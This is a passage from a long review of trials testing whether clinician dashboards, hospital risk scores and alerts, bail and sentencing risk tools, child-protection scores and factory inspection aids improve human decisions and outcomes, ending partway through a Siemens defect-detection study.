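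Researchers can separate a dashboard's effect from that of the extra help by giving the help to everyone. In a trial at a US telemedicine practice, all 45 clinicians received education and about half also received a dashboard. Antibiotic prescribing for colds and bronchitis fell further in the dashboard group, but prescribing for sinusitis and sore throats did not. In another Scottish trial, every practice received educational material, and those that also received feedback had 12% lower odds of high-risk prescribing. McCarthy and colleagues class this as a combined intervention, but the feedback accounts for the difference between the groups. Dashboards can therefore have some effect of their own.

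Whether a study finds an effect also depends on which outcome it measures. McCarthy and colleagues found effects in four of six studies of potentially inappropriate prescribing, but in only three of eight on antibiotics. They suggest that doctors often prescribe dangerous drug combinations by oversight and readily correct them once told, whereas prescribing an antibiotic is usually a deliberate choice. In a Danish trial of feedback on diabetes care, prescriptions for several kinds of drug rose by 11 to 21 percentage points, but patients' average blood sugar and cholesterol did not change.

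People can also improve their scores by changing what they record. *Mixed-method evaluation of interactive provider dashboards for comparison of outpatient antibiotic prescribing* (2026) followed seven US walk-in clinics that reported how often each clinician gave antibiotics for conditions that never need them. Clinicians' use of those diagnoses fell by 24%, and some admitted to changing their diagnosis codes. If a doctor gives an antibiotic for a cold but records sinusitis, the doctor's score improves even though the patient takes the same drug. Not all of the change was relabelling, because antibiotic use across all visits fell by 8% at first, though it then rose again by about 1% a month.

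### From opening the dashboard to acting on it

The most common practical failure is that professionals rarely or never use the dashboard. In the trial by Linder and colleagues, only 28% of clinicians with the dashboard ever opened it, and more than half of those opened it only once. *State-of-the-art Dashboards on Clinical Indicator Data to Support Reflection on Practice* (Bucalon, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) describes another trial in which the number of users fell from 40 in February to 30 in April. Dashboards in that review scored between 73 and 87.5 out of 100 for usability, so poor design is not an obvious cause. In *IMPlementing IMProved Asthma self-management as RouTine (IMP2ART) in UK primary care* (2026), most of the staff interviewed had not studied their feedback reports, although those who had were positive about them.

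Getting professionals to look at a dashboard may not be enough to change what they do. In a trial summarised by Physician's Weekly, researchers sent feedback with a dashboard link to about half of 1,401 English practices that prescribed a lot of broad-spectrum antibiotics. The practices that were sent feedback were more likely to view their dashboards than those in the comparison group. But according to McCarthy and colleagues, the broad-spectrum share was only 0.3 percentage points lower with plain feedback, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback designed with behavioural science did slightly worse than plain feedback.

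Readers may also doubt the figures. Ivers and Foy list "my patients are different" and "the data are inadequate" among common reactions to poor results, and accept that both are sometimes true. In *Audit and group feedback in nursing home physician groups*, physicians doubted the figures when they did not recognise their own practice in them, and groups often blamed data quality or temporary staff.

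Some doctors may hesitate to make a recommended change because they fear it will harm patients, and a dashboard can address this by also showing patient outcomes. In *Peer and Patient Feedback to Increase Adherence to Postoperative Opioid Prescribing Guidelines*, Agarwal, Ebert and colleagues gave 143 surgical clinicians monthly comparisons with their peers, along with their patients' own reports of pain. More of their prescriptions then followed the guidelines, though the design doesn't show which kind of feedback mattered.

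Professionals who are willing to act on feedback may still be unable to improve a measure that also depends on other people. Ivers and Foy describe a trial in 144 practices in West Yorkshire that combined quarterly feedback with training visits and computer tools. High-risk prescribing, which clinicians control, fell from 7.2% to 5.2%, but diabetes control, which also depends on patients, did not improve.

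Finally, someone has to act on the feedback. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* examined 62 older feedback trials and found that 61% gave people neither an explicit goal nor an action plan. The cardiac rehabilitation teams in Coiera's example made plans but carried out few of them.

In the one dashboard-only study that McCarthy and colleagues count as a success, the next step was unusually clear. The study sent Scottish practices the names of patients with inappropriate inhaler prescriptions, with a copy to the pharmacist who supported each practice. About 80% of these practices checked at least one patient's record, and 63% consulted at least one patient. By the end, the practices that were sent names averaged 3.7 fewer patients with such prescriptions than the comparison practices. The trial did not test the names and the pharmacist's copy separately, so either could have made the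 difference.

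## What happens when risk scores and alerts enter working hospitals?

Unlike most performance dashboards, which describe past care, risk scores and alerts on a ward concern patients whom staff might still help. Researchers can therefore test whether these tools reduce deaths or the need for intensive care.

An accurate model doesn't guarantee better outcomes for patients. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of tools for deciding which emergency patients to treat first. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the predicted event higher than one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The pooled figure was 0.874 in four studies of adults who became critically ill, but Ashour and El-Banna conclude that such figures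 do not establish that patients fare better.

### An accurate score that changed one plan

The MARS-ED trial in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, tested a score called RISKINDEX, which estimates a patient's risk of death within 31 days from age, sex and routine blood tests. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), 1,303 emergency patients took part. For 644 of them, chosen at random, the physician saw the score after examining the patient and making a preliminary plan.

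The score had an area under the curve of 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the physicians' own judgements, such as how ill the patient seemed. Yet the score changed the treatment plan for only one of the 644 patients. Forty-five patients died in each group, and admissions, intensive care use and length of stay were similar.

The score was higher than the physicians expected for 27% of patients and lower for 25%, so many physicians had a reason to reconsider. But a doctor can't learn from a raised risk of death what is wrong or which treatment would help. The physicians had also already settled on a plan, and 62.5% of all the patients were going to be admitted anyway. For some patients, the new estimate may not have been high or low enough to justify a different plan.

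The trial can't separate these reasons. It was also too small to estimate the effect on deaths precisely, since a true difference of almost three percentage points in either direction would fit the result. The finding about plans is much more certain, because with one change in 644, the true rate is very unlikely to exceed 1%. Physicians reported these changes themselves, so they may have missed a subtler influence, but the similar admission rates suggest that any influence was small.

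### Recommendations from a control tower

At Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis, an anaesthesiologist and a few colleagues monitored operations remotely from a room called the Anesthesiology Control Tower. Their dashboard showed every operation in progress, with alerts based on live readings and a model's predictions of each patient's risk of complications. They sent recommendations to operating room staff by message or phone. Each day, a computer randomly assigned each operating room to this support or usual care.

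The trial covered 71,927 operations between 2019 and 2023 and found no benefit.

| Outcome | With the tower | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Respiratory failure | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Kidney injury | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Delirium, among patients tested for it | 32.7% | 32.1% |

Even a trial of this size can miss an effect that reaches few patients. Tower staff contacted the operating room about an alert in 6.3% of the supported operations. If those patients had a 9% risk of death, five times the average, and the contact cut it by a fifth, overall mortality would fall by only about 0.11 percentage points. The trial's interval, from 0.2 points lower to 0.3 points higher, includes a reduction of that size.

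The same staff also treated patients in both groups. An anaesthesiologist who was reminded about blood sugar in one room might manage it better in the next, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Tower staff also contacted rooms in the usual-care group when they saw immediate danger, and did so about alerts in 0.7% of those operations. The researchers add that the most common alerts were only weakly connected to the four outcomes, and that the hospital's specialist teams already caught many problems.

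The trial tested a whole service, in which the remote team used the predictions to choose cases and explain risks, so it provides little evidence about the predictions themselves. The service made no detectable difference in a well-staffed hospital.

### A coloured icon and fewer deaths

CONCERN, the early warning system that adds a green, yellow or red icon to the hospital's patient list, required less of staff than the tower did but had a much better result. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 units in four US hospitals to show the icon or not, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays.

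The model uses nurses' record-keeping patterns to estimate, every hour, a patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 24 hours. A nurse who is worried about a patient tends to take extra measurements and write extra comments, sometimes before the vital signs change much. Doctors who open the patient list can then see that a nurse may be worried. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* quotes Rossetti as saying that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expertise.

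The icon didn't interrupt anyone or require a response, and the hospitals kept their existing rules for calling help.

| Outcome | With the icon | Usual care | Adjusted comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 181 of 33,024 (0.55%) | 265 of 27,869 (0.95%) | 36% lower risk (22% to 47%) |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 25% higher risk (9% to 43%) |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | About 9% shorter |

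NEJM Clinician calculates one death avoided for every 250 patients. That figure probably overstates the icon's benefit, because it uses unadjusted rates and 12 of the 37 usual-care units were intensive care units, compared with 9 of the 37 units with the icon. Applying the adjusted reduction to the usual-care death rate gives about one death avoided for every 300 patients, which would still be a large benefit for such a cheap display.

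A harder problem is that the researchers counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so someone who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer. The icon led to more transfers, which could have removed some deaths from the count, but this can't explain the whole difference. At the usual-care rates, the icon group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It had 133 fewer deaths but only 58 more transfers, and it also had less sepsis.

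The researchers also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any serious event. Staff made decisions about these orders after they could see the icon, so a red icon might have prompted more conversations about them and led to more dying patients being excluded from the icon group.

Patients also moved between units with and without the icon. Rossetti and colleagues had planned to compare whole units, but instead assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. A patient who benefited from the icon and then moved could count as a usual-care patient. That would make the icon seem less effective, while other patterns of movement could make it seem more effective.

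Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, planned a trial on an 85-bed heart floor at the University of Virginia. Their display, CoMET, uses continuous heart and breathing signals to show how far a patient's risk has risen. They randomly assigned groups of rooms to show it or not, and drew new assignments every two months. They would stop counting a patient's hours if the patient changed beds. They expected 11% of patients to drop out of the main comparison because the patient moved or the room's assignment changed.

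Stopping the count when a patient moves keeps that patient from contributing to the wrong group, but it weakens the randomisation. The results could be biased unless patients who move have about the same risk as those who stay, given what the analysis accounts for. Staff may move a patient who is getting better or worse. The same nurses would also care for patients in both kinds of room, and could apply what they learned from the display to everyone.

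Keim-Malpass and colleagues cite an earlier trial of a similar display in more than 3,000 babies with very low birth weight, in which showing a risk score based on heart rate lowered mortality by 20%. That score warned mainly of sepsis, which doctors can test for and treat with antibiotics. Adults on a heart ward can deteriorate for many more reasons, so clinicians have more to work out when they see the same kind of warning.

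### A warning on the doctor's phone

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested an alert for physicians in Taiwan. A model used patients' electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, to estimate their risk of death. If a patient's risk was higher than that of 95% of a reference population, the patient's physician received a warning, which Veeva's *Applying an artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiographic system for reducing mortality* describes as a smartphone message. About one in ten hospital patients exceeded the cut-off, because they were sicker than the reference population.

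The trial randomised 15,965 patients under the care of 39 physicians. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The risk of death was 17% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 1% to 30%, so the true benefit could be very small. Among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, the risk was 31% lower (10% to 47%). This larger reduction is consistent with a real effect, since only those patients could trigger a warning.

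High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care. Their rate of death from heart disease was 0.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group. These percentages are based on few deaths, roughly 2 and 19 if each group had about 800 high-risk patients. Lin and colleagues say they don't fully know how the alert reduced mortality.

Because each patient was randomised separately, the same physician could have patients in both groups. If the alerts made physicians more watchful with all their patients, the difference between the groups would shrink. But if physicians rushed to patients with warnings, they might have less time for equally sick patients without them, and the alert would look more effective than it would be if every patient had it. Several of the researchers could profit from sales of the system outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

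*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes this trial as the only randomised one it included whose main outcome was a reduction in deaths.

Another alert from Taiwan flagged electrocardiograms that showed a heart attack caused by a blocked artery. The well-established treatment is to reopen the artery with a small balloon. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, the trial included 43,234 patients. Among those treated through the emergency department, the alert cut the median time from arrival to the balloon from 96 minutes to 82.

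### Using a threshold in place of a lottery

At Stanford Hospital, nurses and physicians received an alert when a patient's deterioration score reached 65 out of 100. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* compared patients just above and just below that threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. Comparing all patients who triggered an alert with all those who didn't would not isolate the alert's effect, because patients with high scores are sicker.

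A patient whose score peaks at 65.1 triggers an alert and one whose score peaks at 64.9 does not, though the first is hardly sicker. A small error in a blood pressure reading could move either patient across the threshold, so whether a patient near it triggers an alert is almost random.

The researchers plotted how often patients at each score needed urgent help and fitted one line to the points below 65 and another to the points above. Both lines should rise, because higher scores mean greater risk. If the alert had no effect, the lines should meet at 65. If it helped, the second line should start lower than the first one ended. In symbols, the effect is

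(average outcome as the score approaches 65 from above) − (average outcome as the score approaches 65 from below)

For example, if the lower line reached 35% at the threshold and the upper line began at 25%, the estimated effect would be a fall of 10 percentage points. The actual estimate was a fall of 10.4 points (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1) in the share of patients who had a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The rapid response team are clinicians who come to the bedside when a ward patient gets worse.

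Several checks supported the result. Patients on the two sides of the threshold had similar ages and other illnesses, and scores did not bunch on one side. Before the hospital introduced the alert, the lines showed no significant gap at 65. But the estimate depended partly on how many patients the researchers included. They used those within 7 points of the threshold, fewer than 1,000 of the 9,938 admitted. When they widened the range beyond 9 points, the estimate's interval included zero.

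The method measures the effect only for patients with scores near 65. The effect may differ at other scores, since staff may already recognise a patient with a score of 90 as seriously ill and may be able to do little for one with a score of 40. The method also measures the alert together with the staff meeting and checklist that came with it, so it can't separate their effects.

The outcome is also hard to interpret. Two of its three parts, the call to the rapid response team and the transfer to intensive care, are decisions by staff. If the meeting replaced a call, the rate would fall even if no patient was healthier. Deaths did not change detectably (0.4 points lower, with an interval from 6.4 lower to 5.6 higher). At Stanford, fewer transfers counted towards success, whereas Rossetti and colleagues argue that the extra transfers in the CONCERN trial helped to save lives. Either interpretation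 could be right, because a transfer may mean that staff failed to prevent a decline or that they noticed it in time, and the number of transfers alone doesn't show which.

A health system in New Jersey used the same score, the Epic Deterioration Index, to call the rapid response team directly. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports that the death rate among high-risk patients in 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, adds that the teams were activated more often. The odds of death fell by 24% before adjustment for patients' risk and by 18% after it. Some of the apparent gain therefore came from differences between the patients, and other differences may remain because the study was not randomised.

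In a 2014 randomised trial cited in the Stanford paper, Kollef and colleagues also sent automated alerts to a rapid response team but found no significant difference in transfers to intensive care. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* found 12 studies of alerting systems that had measured mortality. Survival improved in five and did not change significantly in the other seven.

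### Conversations about dying, and kidney alerts

In a trial reported in 2020, Manz and colleagues tried to get cancer doctors at the University of Pennsylvania to talk to seriously ill patients about their wishes. A model identified patients at high risk of dying within six months. Doctors received a list of high-risk patients with upcoming appointments, a text message on the day of the appointment, and weekly emails comparing how often they and their colleagues held such conversations. The share of high-risk patients' visits with a recorded conversation rose from 3.6% to 15.2%.

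A longer follow-up, published in 2023, found that 7.5% of the patients who died had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, down from 10.4% before the programme. The programme did not detectably change the use of hospice care. Because it combined the model with several prompts, the trial can't show how much the predictions contributed. Doctors might also have held more conversations if the patients had been picked by a simpler rule.

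The second trial tested alerts about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that software can detect from blood tests. In 2021, Wilson and colleagues reported results for 6,030 patients in six US hospitals. Clinicians in the alert group saw a pop-up that offered a set of relevant orders. Overall, the alert did not reduce the combined rate of worsening injury, dialysis and death. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the usual-care group.

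No one has established why. These hospitals had only 765 of the patients, so chance may have exaggerated the difference. But clinicians had no drug that would cure the injury, and extra fluids, tests or changes of medicine can harm some patients. An alert could therefore plausibly cause harm when clinicians feel they should act but have no clearly effective treatment.

Studies of kidney alerts also show why randomisation matters. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier non-randomised studies, seven of which found better patient outcomes. The three randomised trials were less favourable, and two of them found signs of harm in some patient groups. In a before-and-after study, *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle*, deaths fell after a South American hospital introduced an alert with a set of recommended steps. More patients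 in the later period had mild injuries that did not progress, which may be because the alert helped or because patients in that period were less ill to begin with.

Wilson's group later tested a more specific alert in a trial known as ELAIA-2. The alert listed the patient's current drugs that could affect the kidneys. Clinicians stopped such a drug within a day for about 61% of patients with the alert and 56% without it, but patients' overall outcomes did not improve detectably. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a 2024 meta-analysis, describes both trials as raising doubts about whether these alerts reduce deaths.

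### False alarms and alert fatigue

Each alert takes time from clinicians' other work. Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after receiving too many, especially false ones. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, depending on the study.

A high override rate can reflect false alerts rather than clinicians ignoring good advice. Testing on past patients suggested that, at Stanford's threshold of 65, about one alert in five would come before a real deterioration, and the alerts would catch about one deterioration in five. Even a nurse with perfect judgement would therefore find no emergency after about 80% of the alerts. To detect alert fatigue, a hospital has to check whether staff respond to a smaller share of true alerts as the total number of alerts rises.

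*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a Korean study, followed 2,906 ward patients who had triggered an alert. Clinicians reassessed or treated 48.4% of them within 24 hours, though they were not required to. Among patients who got no response, 2.07% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 1.06% of those who got one. The researchers attribute the difference to the responses. But clinicians chose which patients to reassess or treat, so the groups may have differed from the start. Almost 98% of the patients without a response did not have an arrest, so many of the decisions not to respond may have been reasonable.

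*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a published plan for a stepped-wedge trial of such a system, in which groups start using it at different times in a random order. This design allows a comparison that does not depend on which alerts clinicians choose to answer.

Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by raising the alert threshold, which removes false alarms but misses more patients; lowering it does the reverse. Ashour and El-Banna modelled AI use in emergency triage and projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, along with 45 to 120 more false alarms. That is roughly three or four extra false alarms for each extra patient found, which many hospitals would accept if each check took a few minutes. The projections rely on assumed rates, and no hospital has observed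 these results.

Software can also send fewer repeat alerts. If a model recalculates a score every 15 minutes and the score stays above the threshold for six hours, a simple system could send about 24 alerts about one patient. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a rule that sends one alert when the episode begins and another only if the risk rises well above its starting level. According to the paper, this reduces the burden of alerts but doesn't make the model more accurate.

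With nurses' workload in mind, Keim-Malpass and colleagues suggested that a nurse assess any patient whose score had risen by two or more within three hours. In past data, this happened two or three times a day on each ward, or about once every three shifts for each nurse. *An Intraoperative Telemedicine Program to Improve Perioperative Quality Measures*, which reports the control tower's pilot trial, explains that remote clinicians would review alerts so that the operating room received only the important ones. The main trial shows that filtering alerts alone doesn't guarantee better outcomes.

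CONCERN did not interrupt staff, who saw its icon when they opened a list they were already using. A passive display is less annoying than an interruption, but a busy clinician can overlook it.

### Does a score need an action attached?

A common explanation for these mixed results is that scores work when they are tied to an action. A doctor told only that a patient is at high risk may not know what to do, whereas an alert with a recommendation, such as a team meeting or a particular treatment, makes the next step clear. The table compares the trials on this and other features.

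| Trial | Who received the information | When | Was an action specified? | Was there an effective treatment? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS-ED | Emergency physician | After a preliminary plan | No | Depended on the illness | One plan in 644 changed |
| Control tower | Anaesthesia staff, through a remote team | Before and during surgery | Yes, recommendations | For some of the problems | No detectable benefit |
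| CONCERN | Nurses, doctors and other prescribers | Throughout the stay | No | Depended on the illness | Fewer deaths, more transfers |
| Mortality alert from electrocardiograms | Patient's physician | When the reading showed high risk | A warning | Depended on the illness | Fewer deaths |
| Heart attack alert | Hospital clinicians | When the reading suggested an attack | Yes, in established practice | Yes | Treatment 14 minutes sooner |
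| Stanford | Nurse and physician | When the score reached 65 | Yes, a meeting and checklist | Depended on the illness | Fewer escalations, no clear change in deaths |
| Cancer prompts | Cancer doctors | Before and on the day of a visit | Yes, a conversation | The conversation was itself the aim | More conversations |
| Kidney alert | Treating clinicians | After a blood test showed injury | Optional orders | Mostly supportive care | No overall benefit, more deaths in two hospitals |

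The explanation fits MARS-ED, Stanford, the heart attack alert and the cancer prompts. It doesn't fit CONCERN, which has the most impressive result in the table but left the response entirely to staff. The newborn display also lowered mortality without the kind of meeting that Stanford required. The control tower is an exception too, because experienced clinicians sent specific recommendations but patients did no better. The kidney trials are another, because naming the drugs to reconsider changed prescribing but didn't clearly help patients.

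These eight trials differ too much to establish a rule. They vary in their patients, staffing, models, size and outcomes. Success in the cancer trial meant that a doctor held a conversation, while success in the control tower trial meant fewer deaths or serious complications. The Stanford alert would not have met the control tower trial's standard either.

What the information adds and when it arrives may matter as much as whether it comes with a specified action. CONCERN showed doctors that a nurse was watching a patient unusually closely. They might not have known this, and they could still change the patient's care. RISKINDEX reached physicians after they had made a plan, and it summarised blood tests they could already see. An instruction may help staff who don't know how to respond, but it can't make up for late information or an untreatable condition. This explanation was also devised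 to fit known results, so it needs to be tested separately.

Such a test would use one model in one set of hospitals. Some units, chosen at random, would see only the score. Others would see the same score with a required response, such as a bedside check within 30 minutes. A third group would make the same bedside checks without the score, on patients chosen by the hospital's existing rules. Comparing the first two groups would show what the required response adds to the display, and comparing the last two would show whether the model is better than the existing rules at identifying which patients to check.

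## What has been found in courts, child protection and factories?

Some decision makers can soon find out whether they were right, and others may never find out. This affects how well researchers can measure the benefit of a display, and may also affect how large the benefit is. Hospital staff usually learn within days whether a patient has deteriorated. A factory inspector can check a circuit board for a missing part in seconds. But a judge who keeps someone in jail never learns what that person would have done if released, and a social worker who decides not to visit a family may hear nothing more about it.

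### A risk score for bail decisions

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether to release the person without payment or require cash bail, a sum the person must deposit to leave jail. Dozens of jurisdictions give judges a tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for this decision. It uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, but not their race or gender. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a flag for the risk of violent crime. A local formula then turns the scores and flag into a recommendation.

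*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the PSA in about half of 1,891 cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the PSA and 75.5% with it, according to counts in a 2024 preprint of the paper. The judge demanded cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way. With the PSA, the judge released fewer people for whom the recommendation was bail, and demanded bail from fewer people for whom the recommendation was release. The PSA had some influence on who had to pay, but this doesn't show whether the judge made better decisions.

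### Outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose a judge sets bail that a man can't afford, so he stays in jail until his trial. The bail was unnecessary if he would have stayed out of trouble after release, but nobody can observe what he would have done. This is the selective-outcome problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes researchers can see. Counting only new arrests among released people would be misleading, because a judge who released only the few safest-looking people would have an excellent record.

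Random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose a judge handles two randomly assigned groups of 1,000 arrested people and sees a risk score only for the second group.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then a new arrest | 100 | 90 |
| Released, no new arrest | 600 | 610 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 300 |

Nobody knows how many of the 300 people in each bail group would have stayed out of trouble. But because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number of them. If the judge released ten more of these people with the score, then about ten fewer of them had to pay bail. The score therefore prevented about ten mistaken releases and ten unnecessary bail decisions, even though the total number of mistakes in each group is unknown.

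Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's mistakes, either overall or among men, women, white people or non-white people. These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial. With fewer than 1,000 cases in each group, the study could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points.

The researchers also estimated how the PSA would have done if its recommendations had been final. No group in the trial worked this way, so they calculated the best and worst results that would fit the data. Even the best result had more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions. The paper's summary says that replacing the judge would worsen decisions, but the data clearly supported this only if an unnecessary bail decision counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data did not show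 whether the judge or the PSA was better.

### Stricter judges in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. The judges decided from paper files without a hearing, and they were much stricter than the PSA. In 52.7% of all cases decided without the PSA, judges demanded bail although it recommended release, compared with 46.1% of all cases decided with it.

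The paper's figures are detailed enough to apply the method from the invented example.

| Per 1,000 cases | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then a new arrest | 22 | 30 |
| Released, no new arrest | 161 | 206 |
| Cash bail or no release | 817 | 764 |

With the PSA, judges made about 45 fewer unnecessary bail decisions per 1,000 cases and about eight more mistaken releases. The mistaken releases would cancel out the benefit only if each were more than five times as bad as an unnecessary bail decision. Across all cases, including those where people had to pay bail, about 16% were followed by a new arrest without the PSA and 17% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

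This simple comparison suggests that the PSA helped Utah judges release more people with little harm to public safety. The Wisconsin judge, who was already more lenient than the recommendations and had held a hearing, may have had less to gain from it for those reasons. Neither trial tested these explanations.

Imai and colleagues argue that counting mistakes in this way is too simple because it ignores the effect of bail. Suppose two people each have a 40% risk of a new arrest if released without payment. Bail would lower the first person's risk to 10% but leave the second person's at 40%. They have the same risk score, but only the first is a good candidate for bail. Bail could even raise the risk for some people. A score that accounted for this would have to estimate what would happen under each possible decision. Imai and colleagues set out the mathematics for evaluating decisions in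 this way, but they don't build such a score.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Supporters of risk scores for sentencing hoped the scores would make decisions more consistent and reserve prison for the most dangerous offenders, according to Stevenson and Doleac's 2018 brief. Virginia introduced such scores for people convicted of serious crimes. In an early version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges then gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but appeared to use the scores less over time.

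In the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in imprisonment. Judges systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing crime. For example, a judge might show mercy to a young offender even though young people are more likely to reoffend. Following the score more closely might then reduce crime but lead to sentences the judge considers unjust.

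*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice, concludes that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### A score for child protection teams

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a risk score in a large Colorado county. They could measure harm to children from hospital records whether or not anyone had investigated the family, so they avoided much of the difficulty researchers face in courts.

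In this county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to discuss new reports of abuse or neglect. They send an investigator to about 30% of the families. For a random selection of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of entering foster care within two years. A score of 15 meant a 14% risk and a score of 20 meant 48%. The model used the family's past contact with public services but not the new report. A child with no such contact could therefore have a low score even if the report clearly described sexual abuse, which the law requires the county to investigate.

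The trial followed 4,681 children. The table shows the main results, starting 30 days after the first report.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions with an injury, per child | 0.17 | 21% lower | 0.068 |
| Combined index of harm | 0 (by definition) | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% on that index | 1.5% | 60% lower | 0.004 |

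These results are encouraging but not conclusive. The index combines six kinds of hospital visit that the researchers had chosen in advance, and all six became less common. But they had not specified in advance how to combine them or planned to analyse the worst 1%. The score had no detectable effect on new reports to child protection or removals to foster care, although the trial was too small to support firm conclusions about removals. The study is also part of a research programme led partly by the tool's developer.

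Most surprisingly, the teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available, but did not investigate more families in total, or more of the children with high scores. A study that measured only how often the teams followed the score would have found almost no effect.

However, the teams chose different children to investigate when they had the score. Among children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the score, though this result was less certain. Investigators discovered injuries in about 11% of the children the teams chose to investigate, up from about 6% without the score.

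Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could think more about the new report. The teams' notes give some support to this. With the score, teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention family structure, such as siblings or custody, and they were also more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior". The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where the team had written that something was unclear. But the number itself may not have mattered much, because seeing any score might have reminded teams to consider the family's past. The trial did not compare the score with a plain reminder or a written summary.

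A similar trial, which Grimon and Mills attribute to Fitzpatrick and colleagues, found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates in another county. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and it was too small to detect effects on children.

### When the displayed score was wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how professionals use faulty scores in real cases. The county's hotline workers use a similar score, from 1 to 20, to help decide which reports to investigate. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home is high enough, the screen marks the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

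For some time, the software miscalculated some of the inputs, often recording them as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been. Most of the errors were small. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but about 30% of the others. Workers investigated 57% of the cases that the screen wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, compared with 66% of all cases with that mark.

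Workers therefore did not follow the score blindly. They could hear the call and look up the family's records themselves, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New workers who had always used the score might be less careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the screen did not explain the score. An explanation might have helped workers notice the faulty inputs, or discouraged them from looking at the original records.

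The study doesn't show that workers noticed the errors, since they may have judged these cases from the call and the records and given the score little weight. They were better at correcting for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high, except among the highest displayed scores.

It is also hard to tell whether the workers' decisions were right, because even a correctly calculated score can be a poor guide to a particular child. Among investigated families with displayed scores from 11 to 15, more than half of those whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the workers had good reason to investigate the families whose scores were too low. But nobody knows how many of the families they didn't investigate also needed help, which is the selective-outcome problem again.

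### Defects that a worker can see

In factories, people can often check a model's answer immediately. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland to find the defective circuit boards in 200 photographs. All the workers saw a photograph of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from 0 to 100. Some, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions (abnormal spots) in 50 chest X-rays. They all saw a similar score, and some also saw a heat map.

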